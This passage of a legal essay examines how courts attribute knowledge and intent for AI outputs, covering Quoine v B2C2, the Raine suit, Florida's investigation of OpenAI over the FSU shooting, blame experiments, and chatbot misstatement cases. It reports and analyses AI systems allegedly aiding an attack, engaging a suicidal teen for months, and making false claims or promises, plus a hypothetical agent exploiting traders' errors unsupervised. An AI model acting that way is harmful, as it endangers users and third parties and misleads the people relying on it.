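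Under his test, a court could set the trades aside in equity if any reasonable trader on the exchange, knowing what was happening, could only have thought they resulted from a major error. He thought the majority's approach was the artificial one, because it judged the contracts by what Boonen could have foreseen long beforehand and ignored the state of the market on the night, which would be central if two people had made the same deal. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", he wrote, and people who use them do not agree to be bound by obvious malfunctions.

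Mance pointed out that other areas of law also use objective standards. When someone is accused of dishonestly helping another person to breach a trust, for example, a court first finds out what the helper actually knew and then judges the helper's honesty by ordinary standards. This comparison supports Mance's use of an objective standard, but not his assumption that B2C2 knew facts that nobody there had yet seen. His test is better understood as a rule about when a trader may keep a windfall than as a way of finding out what the trader knew.

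There is a good case for Mance's approach as a rule about windfalls. It would give the same answer if nobody had been careless and a mouse had chewed through Quoine's cable, which was Mance's own example. The majority's best point against it is that everyone on the exchange had agreed to trade without a last look at the terms, and could have bargained for a right to review the results. Undoing the trades also raises a practical difficulty, because B2C2's software had already resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed them. Mance accepted that a court should protect innocent later buyers, so he would have made the contracts cancellable rather than void from the start. Traders would still have to wait to find out which of their deals were safe.

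### When nobody chose the output

Thorley expected the law on knowledge to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence, where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own", but he did not say how. The appeal judges limited their rule to deterministic programs, which they described both as repeatable and as doing only what somebody had programmed, as if these meant the same thing.

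Both descriptions were true of Boonen's software. A language model with its randomness switched off more or less meets the first description, but still not the second. The majority's reasoning depends on the second, so a party could not bring a language model within the rule merely by showing that its outputs were repeatable.

Suppose B2C2 had used an AI agent built on a language model and had told it to keep offering ether for sale and to avoid losses. The list of orders empties, and the agent offers ether at 10 bitcoin. Identifying the programmer is harder than it was in 2017, when Boonen had written the software, chosen the price and helped to run the firm. The programmer could now be the developer that trained the model, the engineer who connected it to the exchange or the employee who typed the instruction. A court could still examine what each of them knew.

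The majority's next step fails when applied to the agent. The majority traced the output back to the person who had set the program up to produce it, and asked why that person had done so. Boonen could answer because he had chosen the number. None of the people behind the agent chose the price or wrote a rule that led to it, and each could truthfully say they had never thought of a sale at 10 bitcoin. A court that applied the test literally would find no knowledge, and B2C2 would keep the bitcoin, even if the agent had spent weeks exploiting other traders' errors without anyone telling it to.

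Parts of the test would still work. If the employee had told the agent to look for other traders' pricing errors and profit from them, the instruction would show knowledge of the type of mistake and a plan to exploit it. This would be easier to prove than Boonen's reasons for a line of code, because the instruction would be in ordinary language. The test would also cover a person who noticed what the agent was doing and let it continue, since the relevant period runs until the contract is formed. But someone would have to be watching at the time. B2C2's founders monitored their software between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. London winter time, and the trades took place late in the evening.

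The agent might also have written, while working out its offer, that any buyer at this price must be making an error. A court would need evidence of how reliable such a reasoning trace is, but even a perfectly reliable one would not satisfy the majority's test, which concerns what people knew. To use the trace, a court would have to treat the agent's output as B2C2's own knowledge, and the judgment does not provide for that.

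Mance's test needs no change, because it does not depend on anyone having chosen the price. A court would need only the market data and a sense of how traders would interpret it. But the test catches only glaring errors. A price 250 times the market rate is obviously wrong, but an agent that made 2 per cent from each of ten thousand small errors would never produce a trade that looked like a breakdown. To deal with such an agent, a court would need something closer to the second half of the majority's test, perhaps asking whether the firm knew, or should have known, that its agent was profiting from other people's mistakes and kept it running for that reason.

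### Whether a company knows what its software flags

If a firm is responsible only for what its employees notice, it has a reason to let them notice little. This problem is worse for companies whose software is designed to detect danger. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst*, Judge Murrah could combine what several employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge, but some employee had known each piece, whereas a chatbot company may store a warning that no employee ever reads.

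Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. In *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), they allege that OpenAI's moderation software scored every message and image he exchanged with ChatGPT for signs of risk. They say it flagged 377 messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They also say that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded his age and that no conversation was ever cut off, although ChatGPT would refuse a request for the text of a copyrighted book.

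Their lawyers put this under a heading stating that OpenAI "detected the crisis". The paragraphs under it mostly describe what OpenAI's systems tracked, scored and recorded, and name no employee who saw any of it. Some describe only what the technology could have done. For example, the Raines allege that it could analyse whole conversations for patterns and that doing so "would have revealed" warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI did not run this analysis on their son's conversations.

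The scores are mixed evidence. Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50 per cent and 23 above 90 per cent. The photograph of his preparations that Adam sent a few hours before his mother found him scored 0 per cent. If that is right, it is strong evidence that the detection software was poor, but also evidence against the idea that OpenAI's systems had in any sense registered the danger when it was greatest. The Raines answer that the system had months of context by then, and that ChatGPT replied, "I know what you're asking". But a language model's statement about its own knowledge is weak evidence of what the model had registered, and even weaker evidence of what anyone at OpenAI knew.

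How much OpenAI's knowledge matters depends on the claim. The Raines' defective design claim does not require knowledge, but their failure-to-warn claim covers dangers that were "known or knowable" when OpenAI made and distributed the product, and they plead that OpenAI "knew or should have known". Timing is a difficulty, as it was in *Quoine*. OpenAI released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, in May 2024, and flags from the following winter cannot show what it knew in May. They might count if a court decided that a company distributes an online service again each time someone uses it. To show what OpenAI knew at release, the Raines rely on other evidence, including alleged warnings from its safety staff and a testing period cut from months to a week.

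Knowledge matters most for punitive damages, which the Raines also seek. California's Civil Code allows them against a company only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved, for instance by approving the wrongful conduct or knowingly disregarding the danger. An executive's decision about how to handle high scores might meet that standard, but a score in a database would not.

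Treating every flag as actual knowledge would be a mistake, because a company that scanned for signs of suicide would be worse off than a competitor that didn't, even though scanning makes it possible to help. Constructive knowledge avoids this problem because a court can ask what both companies should have found out. Wilful blindness falls between actual and constructive knowledge. The Singapore Court of Appeal called it "Nelsonian knowledge", after the admiral who is said to have put a telescope to his blind eye. Someone who shuts their eyes to the obvious is treated as actually knowing it. To rely on this, the Raines would have to show that people at OpenAI suspected what the flags contained and chose not to look.

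OpenAI's reply, as reported so far, is mainly about causation. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. OpenAI said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he first used it. The repeated directions to seek help support OpenAI on causation, but they may also help the Raines on knowledge. If ChatGPT urged him to get help that often, its software was repeatedly responding to signs of danger, and a jury may wonder why nothing further happened.

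The litigation has since grown to 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court, where the Raines filed theirs, according to the San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* (2026) reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold the company responsible. The Florida State University shooting cases also raise the issue of what a company knows about its chatbot's users.

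### A state of mind in the system

Another approach, used in Australian law, is to look for a company's state of mind in how it has set up its operations. *Productivity Partners v. ACCC*, which the High Court of Australia decided in August 2024, concerned a college that enrolled students in online courses funded by government loans. Recruiters were signing up people who did not understand the debt or had no real prospect of studying. The college used to telephone applicants to check that they understood the agreement, and to withdraw inactive students before they became liable for the fees. In 2015 it dropped both safeguards, and its income rose. The High Court upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably.

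Justice James Edelman drew on systems intentionality, a theory by the law professor Elise Bant. Under this theory, a company's systems, policies and settled practices show what it intends and knows, much as a person's deliberate conduct does. A court can therefore ask what the system was set up to do, and what anyone running it would have to know for it to make sense, without having to find one employee who knew all the relevant facts.

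Under this approach, the question raised by the Raines' allegations would be what OpenAI had arranged to happen when its software detected a user at risk, rather than whether OpenAI knew about Adam. If OpenAI had arranged for the software to record a score and let the conversation continue, the company would be responsible for that arrangement whether or not anyone read the scores. The alleged contrast with copyright requests would also matter more, because it suggests that OpenAI could stop a conversation and had decided which subjects justified doing so.

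The theory also helps with the trading agent. If B2C2 can see that its agent regularly profits from other traders' errors and leaves it running, the profits start to look like part of the business. The theory helps much less with the first such sale, because a system's unexpected behaviour is poor evidence of what its owner intended.

In *Productivity Partners*, managers had removed the safeguards knowing what they were for, so the court could rely on human knowledge and did not test the theory on a machine. The claim was also for unconscionable conduct under an Australian consumer statute, and Californian courts do not have to follow the decision. The theory is best seen as a promising argument that no court has yet applied to software nobody fully scripted.

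### What people think a machine knew

A judge may insist that only people and companies can know things, but a juror who hears that a system "recognised" a danger may still think the system knew about it. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart tested how much people's tendency to attribute knowledge to a system depends on how it is described.

In one study, 347 American participants read about Jarvis, a robot that manages potato fields for a farming company. Jarvis is aware of a 20 per cent chance that a new fertiliser will pollute the groundwater, and uses it anyway. In the first version of the story, Jarvis had concepts such as potato, dollar and yield, but not pollution or human health. In the second, it also had those two concepts, could converse, and formed hypotheses about what people were thinking. The third added something like emotions. Nobody was hurt in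 half the stories, and many people became seriously ill in the rest.

Participants then rated, on seven-point scales, whether Jarvis knew it was putting people's health at risk and how much blame it deserved. Both ratings were much lower for the simplest robot than for the other two. The description of the robot's abilities accounted for about 35 per cent of the variation in knowledge ratings and 13 per cent in blame ratings, which are large effects for a study of this kind. Adding emotions made no significant difference. Participants thought using the fertiliser was about equally wrong whichever robot did it.

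Kneer and Stuart conclude that people start to blame a machine once it has some grasp of other minds. The experiment cannot establish this, because the second robot gained that ability at the same time as the concepts of pollution and human health. Participants may have reasoned, sensibly, that a robot with no concept of health cannot know it is endangering anyone's. They do seem to have meant "knew" literally. In an earlier experiment, the same researchers let people say either that an AI system knew something or that it "knew" it, in inverted commas, and most did not choose the version in inverted commas.

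The results for the company matter more in court, since only the company can be liable. Participants were less inclined to say that the company had known of the risk, or had done wrong by using Jarvis, when Jarvis was one of the two more capable robots. Blame appeared to follow the same pattern, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the robot's abilities explained less than 2 per cent of the variation. Kneer and Stuart interpret this as blame moving from the company to the machine, but participants may just have been judging the company's choice of robot. Leaving a decision about fertiliser to a robot that does not understand what human health is seems more careless than leaving it to one that does.

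How the story ended had little effect on ratings of knowledge, for either the robot or the company. By contrast, the review by Kupfer and colleagues found a link between worse harm and perceived negligence. The ending may have mattered less in the fertiliser story because participants were told the exact risk and that Jarvis was aware of it. In a trial, both the risk and the robot's awareness of it would be in dispute, and the jurors would already know that somebody had died.

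If the effect on the company carries over to juries at all, lawyers on both sides may be describing these systems in ways that hurt their own cases. The Raines' lawyers write that ChatGPT "recognized" an emergency and understood what Adam was asking, which could lead a juror to attribute that knowledge to the chatbot rather than to OpenAI. OpenAI told the court in the Nippon Life case that ChatGPT only predicts text and cannot know anything. A juror who accepted that might well ask why the company let it talk to a suicidal 16-year-old for nearly four hours a day.

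## Ascribing intention and criminal guilt

Civil courts can often decide a case about an AI system without finding that anyone meant harm, but criminal courts usually have to consider the defendant's state of mind, because most crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind. The seriousness of the crime may also depend on which state of mind it was. Someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on what they wanted and what they realised.

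### Intention, knowledge and recklessness

The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, ranks these states of mind. A person acts purposely, the clearest form of intention, if they consciously aim to cause a result. They act knowingly if they are aware that the result is practically certain, whether or not they want it. They act recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

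Suppose someone burns down a warehouse and a guard dies. An arsonist who lit the fire to kill the guard killed purposely. One who wanted only the insurance money but knew the guard was locked inside killed knowingly. One who realised a guard might be there and didn't check was reckless.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all require a mind. To have a purpose is to want something, to know a fact is to be aware of it, and to be reckless is to notice a risk and go ahead anyway. Negligence, the lowest grade in the code and one that criminal law uses sparingly, is different because it covers people who should have noticed a risk but did not.

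Criminal intent is easy to attribute when a user deliberately commits a crime with an AI system's help. The user has the guilty mind, and the system is a means, like a getaway car. It is harder to hold the developer criminally responsible for what the system contributed. The law recognises no mind in the system, and usually nobody at the developer wanted that particular victim hurt or knew that it would happen.

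### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025, a gunman killed two men and wounded six other people near the student union at Florida State University in Tallahassee. The men killed were Robert Morales, a campus dining coordinator, and Tiru Chabba, a regional vice president of a catering company. Phoenix Ikner, a student at the university, has pleaded not guilty to murder and attempted murder, according to Martin (2026) in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. Ikner's trial will not start before June 2027, according to Chaney (2026) in *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*.

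A year after the shooting, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. Prosecutors had read Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT. Announcing the investigation, Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). He told reporters that ChatGPT had advised on which gun to use, which ammunition fitted it and whether the gun would be useful at short range (FOX 13, *Florida launches criminal investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He said it had also advised on what time of day and where on campus there would be more people.

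The legal basis for his comparison is Florida's rule on accomplices. Anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts may count as a "principal", as guilty as the person who carried it out. A person who helped plan a murder could therefore be charged with murder even if they were not at the scene.

OpenAI called the shooting a tragedy and denied responsibility. Its statement, which FOX 13 printed, says that ChatGPT gave factual answers that were widely available in public sources, that it did not encourage illegal activity, and that hundreds of millions of people use it for legitimate purposes. OpenAI also said that, after learning of the shooting, it found an account it believed to be the suspect's and passed the information to the police.

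OpenAI's point that the information was public is a weak answer to a charge of aiding a crime, because a person who looks up a victim's train for a murderer has helped even though anyone can read a timetable. It may better support the claim that the answers made little difference to the attack. The denial of encouragement is relevant to intention, although a person can intend to help a crime without urging anyone to commit it. The point about legitimate users concerns OpenAI's own purpose in offering ChatGPT and is probably its best defence to the criminal allegation.

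The civil cases have moved further than the criminal one. Chabba's widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She argues OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate a plan for imminent harm. In August, a survivor sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*.

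OpenAI has asked the federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It has also raised a free-speech defence, which Joshi was still contesting in October 2026, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

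On 1 June 2026 the state filed its own civil suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law, alleging that they hid serious risks and suppressed safety warnings. The Florida Attorney General's Office described the criminal investigation as ongoing in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) and reported no charges against the company. In September a federal judge sent the state's suit back to Florida state court, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The state has also asked for an order barring OpenAI from developing models without outside guardrails and from offering ChatGPT to minors, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*.

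### Putting a person in the program's place

Uthmeier's comparison keeps the messages and the deaths the same but replaces the program with a person. Lawyers often test a rule by changing one fact, but this substitution changes several. The imagined person understands that the questions may be about real people, can connect a question about ammunition with a later one about crowds, and can decide whether to go on helping. The chat logs do not show that ChatGPT had any of these capacities, only what it wrote, and a listener is likely to assume unknowingly that it had them.

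Florida's accomplice rule depends on intention, though the attorney general's summary left that out. The state's standard jury instruction requires that the defendant had "a conscious intent that the criminal act be done" and meant their words or acts to help. A person who had typed all of ChatGPT's answers would not be guilty without that intent. For example, a shop assistant who explains ammunition to a customer, suspecting nothing, is not an accomplice to the murder the customer later commits.

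Jurors can often infer a human defendant's intention from the defendant's words, because they know from experience what people usually have in mind when they tell somebody where to find a crowd and which gun works at short range. They have no such experience with language models. A model trained to answer questions helpfully might write much the same sentences for a novelist, a frightened student or a killer, so its words are weaker evidence of intention than a person's would be. Researchers have proposed operational tests of intention, but these depend on how a system behaves when its circumstances change, so they can't be carried out just by reading a transcript.

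The result also depends on whom we imagine answering the questions. Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) argues that the questions need not have raised alarm, because most people who contemplate suicide do not become mass shooters, and someone afraid of school shootings might well ask what would follow one at Florida State. These points are fair for a librarian who answers a single question and never sees the reader again, but less persuasive for a friend who hears all of the questions, including the ones about ammunition and the busiest time at the student union.

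Whether ChatGPT was more like the librarian or the friend is partly a technical question. An expert could establish which earlier messages the model had available when it produced each answer, and whether any memory feature carried information between conversations. Uthmeier's comparison doesn't specify whether the imagined person heard one question or all of them. The expert's findings would show which version fits the case, but not that the model intended anything.

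There is still a good case for using the comparison as a standard of conduct. If OpenAI had employed people to answer the same questions, a court would expect it to have trained them to deal with threats of violence. It is hard to see why replacing those people with software should reduce the company's duty to people who might be shot. A court could compare what a careful human adviser would have done with the same messages with what OpenAI had arranged for ChatGPT to do. A civil court could do this without deciding whether ChatGPT has a guilty mind, because negligence does not require one.

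Even then, the court would have to account for how many users OpenAI has. A human adviser might receive a string of alarming questions from one student, but OpenAI receives similar questions from many people, including hunters, crime writers and anxious parents. If it reported them all to the police, it would mostly report innocent people. The comparison with a human adviser is therefore more useful to Joshi than to a prosecutor, and even she would have to show that OpenAI could have identified the dangerous conversation without reporting too many innocent users.

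### What a prosecutor would have to show about OpenAI

Even if ChatGPT could be guilty of a crime, OpenAI would not automatically share its guilt. Uthmeier correctly told reporters that there is "nothing new about corporations being held liable for criminal conduct", but a company's guilt normally comes from the acts and states of mind of people who work for it, and ChatGPT is not one of them. Civil courts have at least considered comparing an AI system to an employee, but that comparison would have to establish much more in a criminal case.

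Uthmeier has also described an investigation that does not need it. He said his office would look at "who knew what, designed what or should have known what". The subpoenas cover OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats, its policies on reporting crime to the police, a list of employees who work on ChatGPT, and management charts for three dates, including the day of the shooting. These requests are sensible if the aim is to find out what people at OpenAI knew and had arranged. However, "should have known" describes negligence, which is not enough to make someone an accomplice to murder.

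Just Security compares two federal prosecutions that suggest prosecutors may need to prove more than a company's knowledge of a crime. Backpage, a classified advertising website, ran many advertisements for prostitution. Its staff edited them to disguise what they offered and coached advertisers on getting past the site's own moderation. Two executives pleaded guilty and juries convicted three others. The delivery company FedEx allegedly kept shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings. Prosecutors dropped that case four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted they could prove that FedEx intended the drugs to be distributed illegally.

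The guide concludes from these cases that a judge or jury will look at how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company shaped its business around the crime. ChatGPT's alleged answers were detailed, like the coaching at Backpage, but that coaching came from employees who knew what it was for. On the other two points, OpenAI is much closer to FedEx, since it offered the same service to everyone and nobody has produced evidence that it set out to attract people planning murders.

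A charge based on recklessness would not require proof that anyone wanted the shooting to happen. Florida's manslaughter statute, for instance, covers deaths caused by "culpable negligence", a serious form of carelessness close to recklessness. The prosecution would then be about OpenAI's own decisions, and the court would not have to decide what ChatGPT intended.

Such charges against manufacturers have a poor record. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, whose fuel tank Ford allegedly knew was dangerous. The jury acquitted Ford. After a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device, but found no basis for charging the company.

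Marjorie Knoller's case shows what strong evidence of awareness looks like. Her two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their San Francisco apartment building. People had repeatedly warned her about the dogs, which had been out of control or threatened people and other dogs in about 30 earlier incidents, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. California's Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of the form of murder at issue only if she was aware that she was endangering another person's life. To prove the same awareness at OpenAI, prosecutors would need similar evidence, such as records of earlier users planning attacks with ChatGPT's help, and proof that a person with authority read them and left the product unchanged. General warnings that chatbots can be harmful would not be enough.

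In September, Uthmeier proposed a law that would impose criminal penalties on companies when their chatbots "engage in crimes" (Espy 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the penalties would include heavy fines, payments to victims and an outside monitor. Uthmeier may have some doubt about whether existing law reaches OpenAI, though he may also want a clearer statute for later cases. If a chatbot "engages" in a crime only when it has the state of mind that the crime requires, prosecutors would still have to prove a chatbot's state of mind. A law that listed the outputs a company must prevent would avoid this problem.

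### The same decision by a human, a company and a robot

Uthmeier's comparison assumes that people would judge a person more severely than a program for the same conduct. Stuart and Kneer tested a similar assumption in *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), in a second experiment with the potato farm and its polluting fertiliser. This time they varied who made the decision. Jarvis was a human employee, a subcontracting company called Jarvis Ltd., or a robot "equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions".

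The study recruited 614 people in the United States through an online marketplace and kept 513, after excluding people who failed an attention check or answered too quickly. Each read one of twelve versions of the story. In every version, the fertiliser polluted the groundwater. Half the versions stated that Jarvis knew this and half that Jarvis did not. In half, a dry season made the pollution severe and many people fell seriously ill, while in the others heavy rain diluted the fertiliser and nobody fell seriously ill. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the action was, how much blame Jarvis deserved, and whether Jarvis "knew" and "wanted" to pollute the water.

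Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution made by far the biggest difference. Participants thought the action much more wrong, and Jarvis much more to blame, when Jarvis knew. Whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot made no significant difference to how wrong they thought the action was. The company received about as much blame as the human, and the robot somewhat less. Overall, participants ascribed similar levels of knowledge and desire to all three. They were more inclined to think that Jarvis wanted the pollution when Jarvis knew about it, but even then their average ratings of that desire were below the middle of the scale.

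Stuart and Kneer take this to show that people readily see a guilty mind in a robot. The results don't establish this for knowledge, because the story told half the participants that the robot knew, and these participants' ratings show only that they accepted the statement. The result for blame is more informative, because once participants accepted that the robot knew, they took its knowledge into account even though it was a machine.

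Participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, whereas people usually blame a human more when harm follows. The researchers call this an inverse outcome effect. They suggest that after real harm, people want to find a human who will answer for it, and so play down the machine's guilt. If so, jurors may be less willing to let a company shift blame onto its AI system than the studies of blame would otherwise suggest, since nearly all trials follow real harm.

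The evidence for this reassuring possibility is thin. The difference between the two endings was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it did not. Participants were also not asked how much blame the farming company that used the robot deserved, so the experiment could not show that blame moved from the robot to the people behind it.

The experiment also did not test whether people ascribe intention. Other studies that Stuart and Kneer review suggest that people's willingness to do so depends on the activity. In one study by Kneer, people were as willing to say that a robot intended to deceive somebody as to say that a human did. In another, by Mikalonytė and Kneer, people refused to ascribe artistic intentions to a system that made pictures, though they accepted that the pictures could be art. A juror might therefore readily believe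 that a chatbot meant to mislead a user but find it absurd to say that it meant to help with a murder.

Social ties may also matter. *Attributions of Intent and Moral Responsibility to AI agents* (Ayad, 2024) is a dataset from four studies of how people judge an AI agent that does something wrong. The first study tested the effect of how intentional the agent seemed and of its social and psychological features. People appeared to judge an agent more leniently if it belonged to a human social network. The other three studies looked for the reason, asking whether people thought such an agent's mind was separate from its programmers' minds and whether they thought it had free will.

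The direction of the effect is surprising, because a machine with friends might be expected to seem more like a person and so more to blame. People may extend to such a machine some of the patience they have with one another. For a companion chatbot that a user has known for months, this could help or hurt the developer, depending on whether jurors who excuse the chatbot also excuse the company or scrutinise it more closely. Ayad's study covered judgements of the agent, so it cannot show which would happen.

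### When a side effect seems intentional

Jurors might still call harm like that in the fertiliser study intentional, despite the low ratings for "wanted". In everyday speech, a person can cause a result intentionally without wanting it, and whether others call it intentional depends partly on whether the result was bad.

In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe found that people were more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was harmful. He gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about a company chairman. In one, a vice president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he does not care at all about the environment and wants only to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the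 other, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little. When the side effect was harmful, 82 per cent said the chairman had brought it about intentionally, compared with 23 per cent when it was helpful.

The chairman's attitude is the same in both stories, so the difference must come from the side effect. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether people are making a mistake. Some think people are so keen to blame the chairman that they misjudge his state of mind. Others think that the everyday idea of acting intentionally has a moral element and that people use it correctly. A court does not need to choose between these views. If a statute defines intention as a conscious object, a juror who uses the everyday idea has applied a different test.

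Allegations against AI companies often resemble Knobe's story. Uthmeier said people should be held accountable if they knew dangerous events might take place and "nevertheless still turned a profit". A juror may feel that such an executive caused the deaths intentionally. Under the Model Penal Code's definitions, Knobe's chairman acted knowingly, because he was told the harm would happen. An executive who knew only that some user might someday commit a crime was at most reckless, and recklessness is not enough to make someone an accomplice under Florida's jury instruction.

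Markus Kneer and Sacha Bourgeois-Gironde tested French judges, who apply these definitions for a living, in *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects* (2017), the first experiment of its kind. The judges showed the same pattern as laypeople. They were more likely to call a side effect intentional if it was bad than if it was good, and they were more inclined to do so the worse it was.

Some of the judges may have been applying a legal rule. Several legal systems treat a result as intended, at least for some purposes, if the defendant foresaw it as practically certain. That could explain why a judge called a foreseen harm intentional, but not why the same judge was less willing to call a foreseen benefit intentional, or why the severity of the harm mattered.

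The study gives good reason to doubt that legal training removes the bias, but it is weaker evidence of what the same judges would do in court, where they have to give reasons. Writing out those reasons may reduce the bias, particularly if the judge has to set out what each executive knew, and when, before turning to what the victims suffered. But in a case like the one in Florida, the judge would still know from the start that two men had died.

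## Whose words and decisions

A company's chatbot can describe a refund policy, make a promise or accuse someone of fraud in words that no employee wrote or read. Government computers issue letters and sort applications in much the same way. If someone relies on the result or is harmed by it, a court may have to decide whose statement or decision it was.

Courts in several countries have started from the premise that a machine has no mind or legal status of its own, and have reached opposite results. Some reason that the machine's words must therefore belong to the organisation that ran it. Others reason that if neither the machine nor any human meant the words, there was no promise or decision to hold anyone to.

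### The airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt booked flights there and back and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy, which was on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not allow claims after travel.

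In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took it to be suggesting "in effect" that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity argument that made the case famous was therefore Rivers's interpretation of the airline's position. The airline's own argument was weak because employers are generally liable for their employees' wrongs, so Air Canada would probably have lost even if the chatbot had counted as an employee.

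Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and held the airline responsible for everything on it. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which means carelessly giving someone wrong information that costs them money when they reasonably rely on it. He found Moffatt's reliance reasonable because customers had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. He awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares.

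The finding of carelessness had the least support. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, and the law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) noted that there was apparently no evidence about who had designed or programmed it. The tribunal seems to have treated the error itself as enough to show carelessness. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) suggests that rulings like this one may in effect make companies strictly liable for what their chatbots say. That describes the result fairly, although an airline that had produced records of careful testing might have done better.

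A person may have written the chatbot's answer in *Moffatt*. The conversation took place less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when many customer-service chatbots gave scripted answers. If an employee wrote this one, it was an ordinary mistake on a website. Rivers did not need to know, because his reasoning applies whether or not a person wrote the answer.

### The German rulings

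The Higher Regional Court of Hamm dealt with a similar argument on 12 May 2026. Aesthetify runs the website of a medical practice belonging to two doctors known in Germany as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. Its chatbot described them as "specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery", a title they did not hold. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a consumer association sued under unfair competition law, and Aesthetify argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statements.

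The court treated the chatbot's answers as Aesthetify's own commercial conduct, and said this would hold even if the company had given the chatbot only correct data. This went further than *Moffatt*, because the company's care made no difference. The ruling was not final, as the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new. According to DLA Piper, a 2025 California statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it "autonomously caused the harm", though they may still dispute causation and foreseeability.

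Air Canada's and Aesthetify's chatbots were answering questions about their owners' businesses, but Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, can be about anyone. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted a publishing house an interim injunction over an overview containing the false accusation that it ran subscription scams. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law treats an ordinary search engine as only indirectly responsible for the pages it links to, so it has to act only after someone has notified it of an obvious violation.

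The Munich court denied Google that protection. It reasoned that an overview turns its sources into a new account and can make claims that appear in none of them. The court treated those claims as Google's own because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. It added that courts had protected search engines because the internet would be unusable if search engines had to check every page, whereas people can manage without overviews.

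Other German courts have taken a similar view. In September 2025, a Hamburg court applied the law of personality rights, which protects reputation among other things, to a false statement that a chatbot had made up. The same month, a Frankfurt court accepted that a company could in principle be liable for such statements under competition law. Vetrugno concludes that a company that deals with the public through generative AI "owns what that system says".

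The Munich and Hamm injunctions are weak evidence that a company would have to compensate a person who had already lost money by believing its chatbot. The Munich order was provisional, and the Hamm ruling is open to appeal. German courts can also order someone to stop repeating a falsehood without finding fault, but a claim for damages usually requires fault.

### The promise of 100,000 yuan

On 29 June 2025, a man surnamed Liang asked a Chinese chatbot app about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it insisted that the campus was real and offered him 100,000 yuan, about $14,400, if it was wrong. Liang then gave it the admissions information from the university's website. The app admitted its mistake and advised him to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, seeking 9,999 yuan from the company behind the app.

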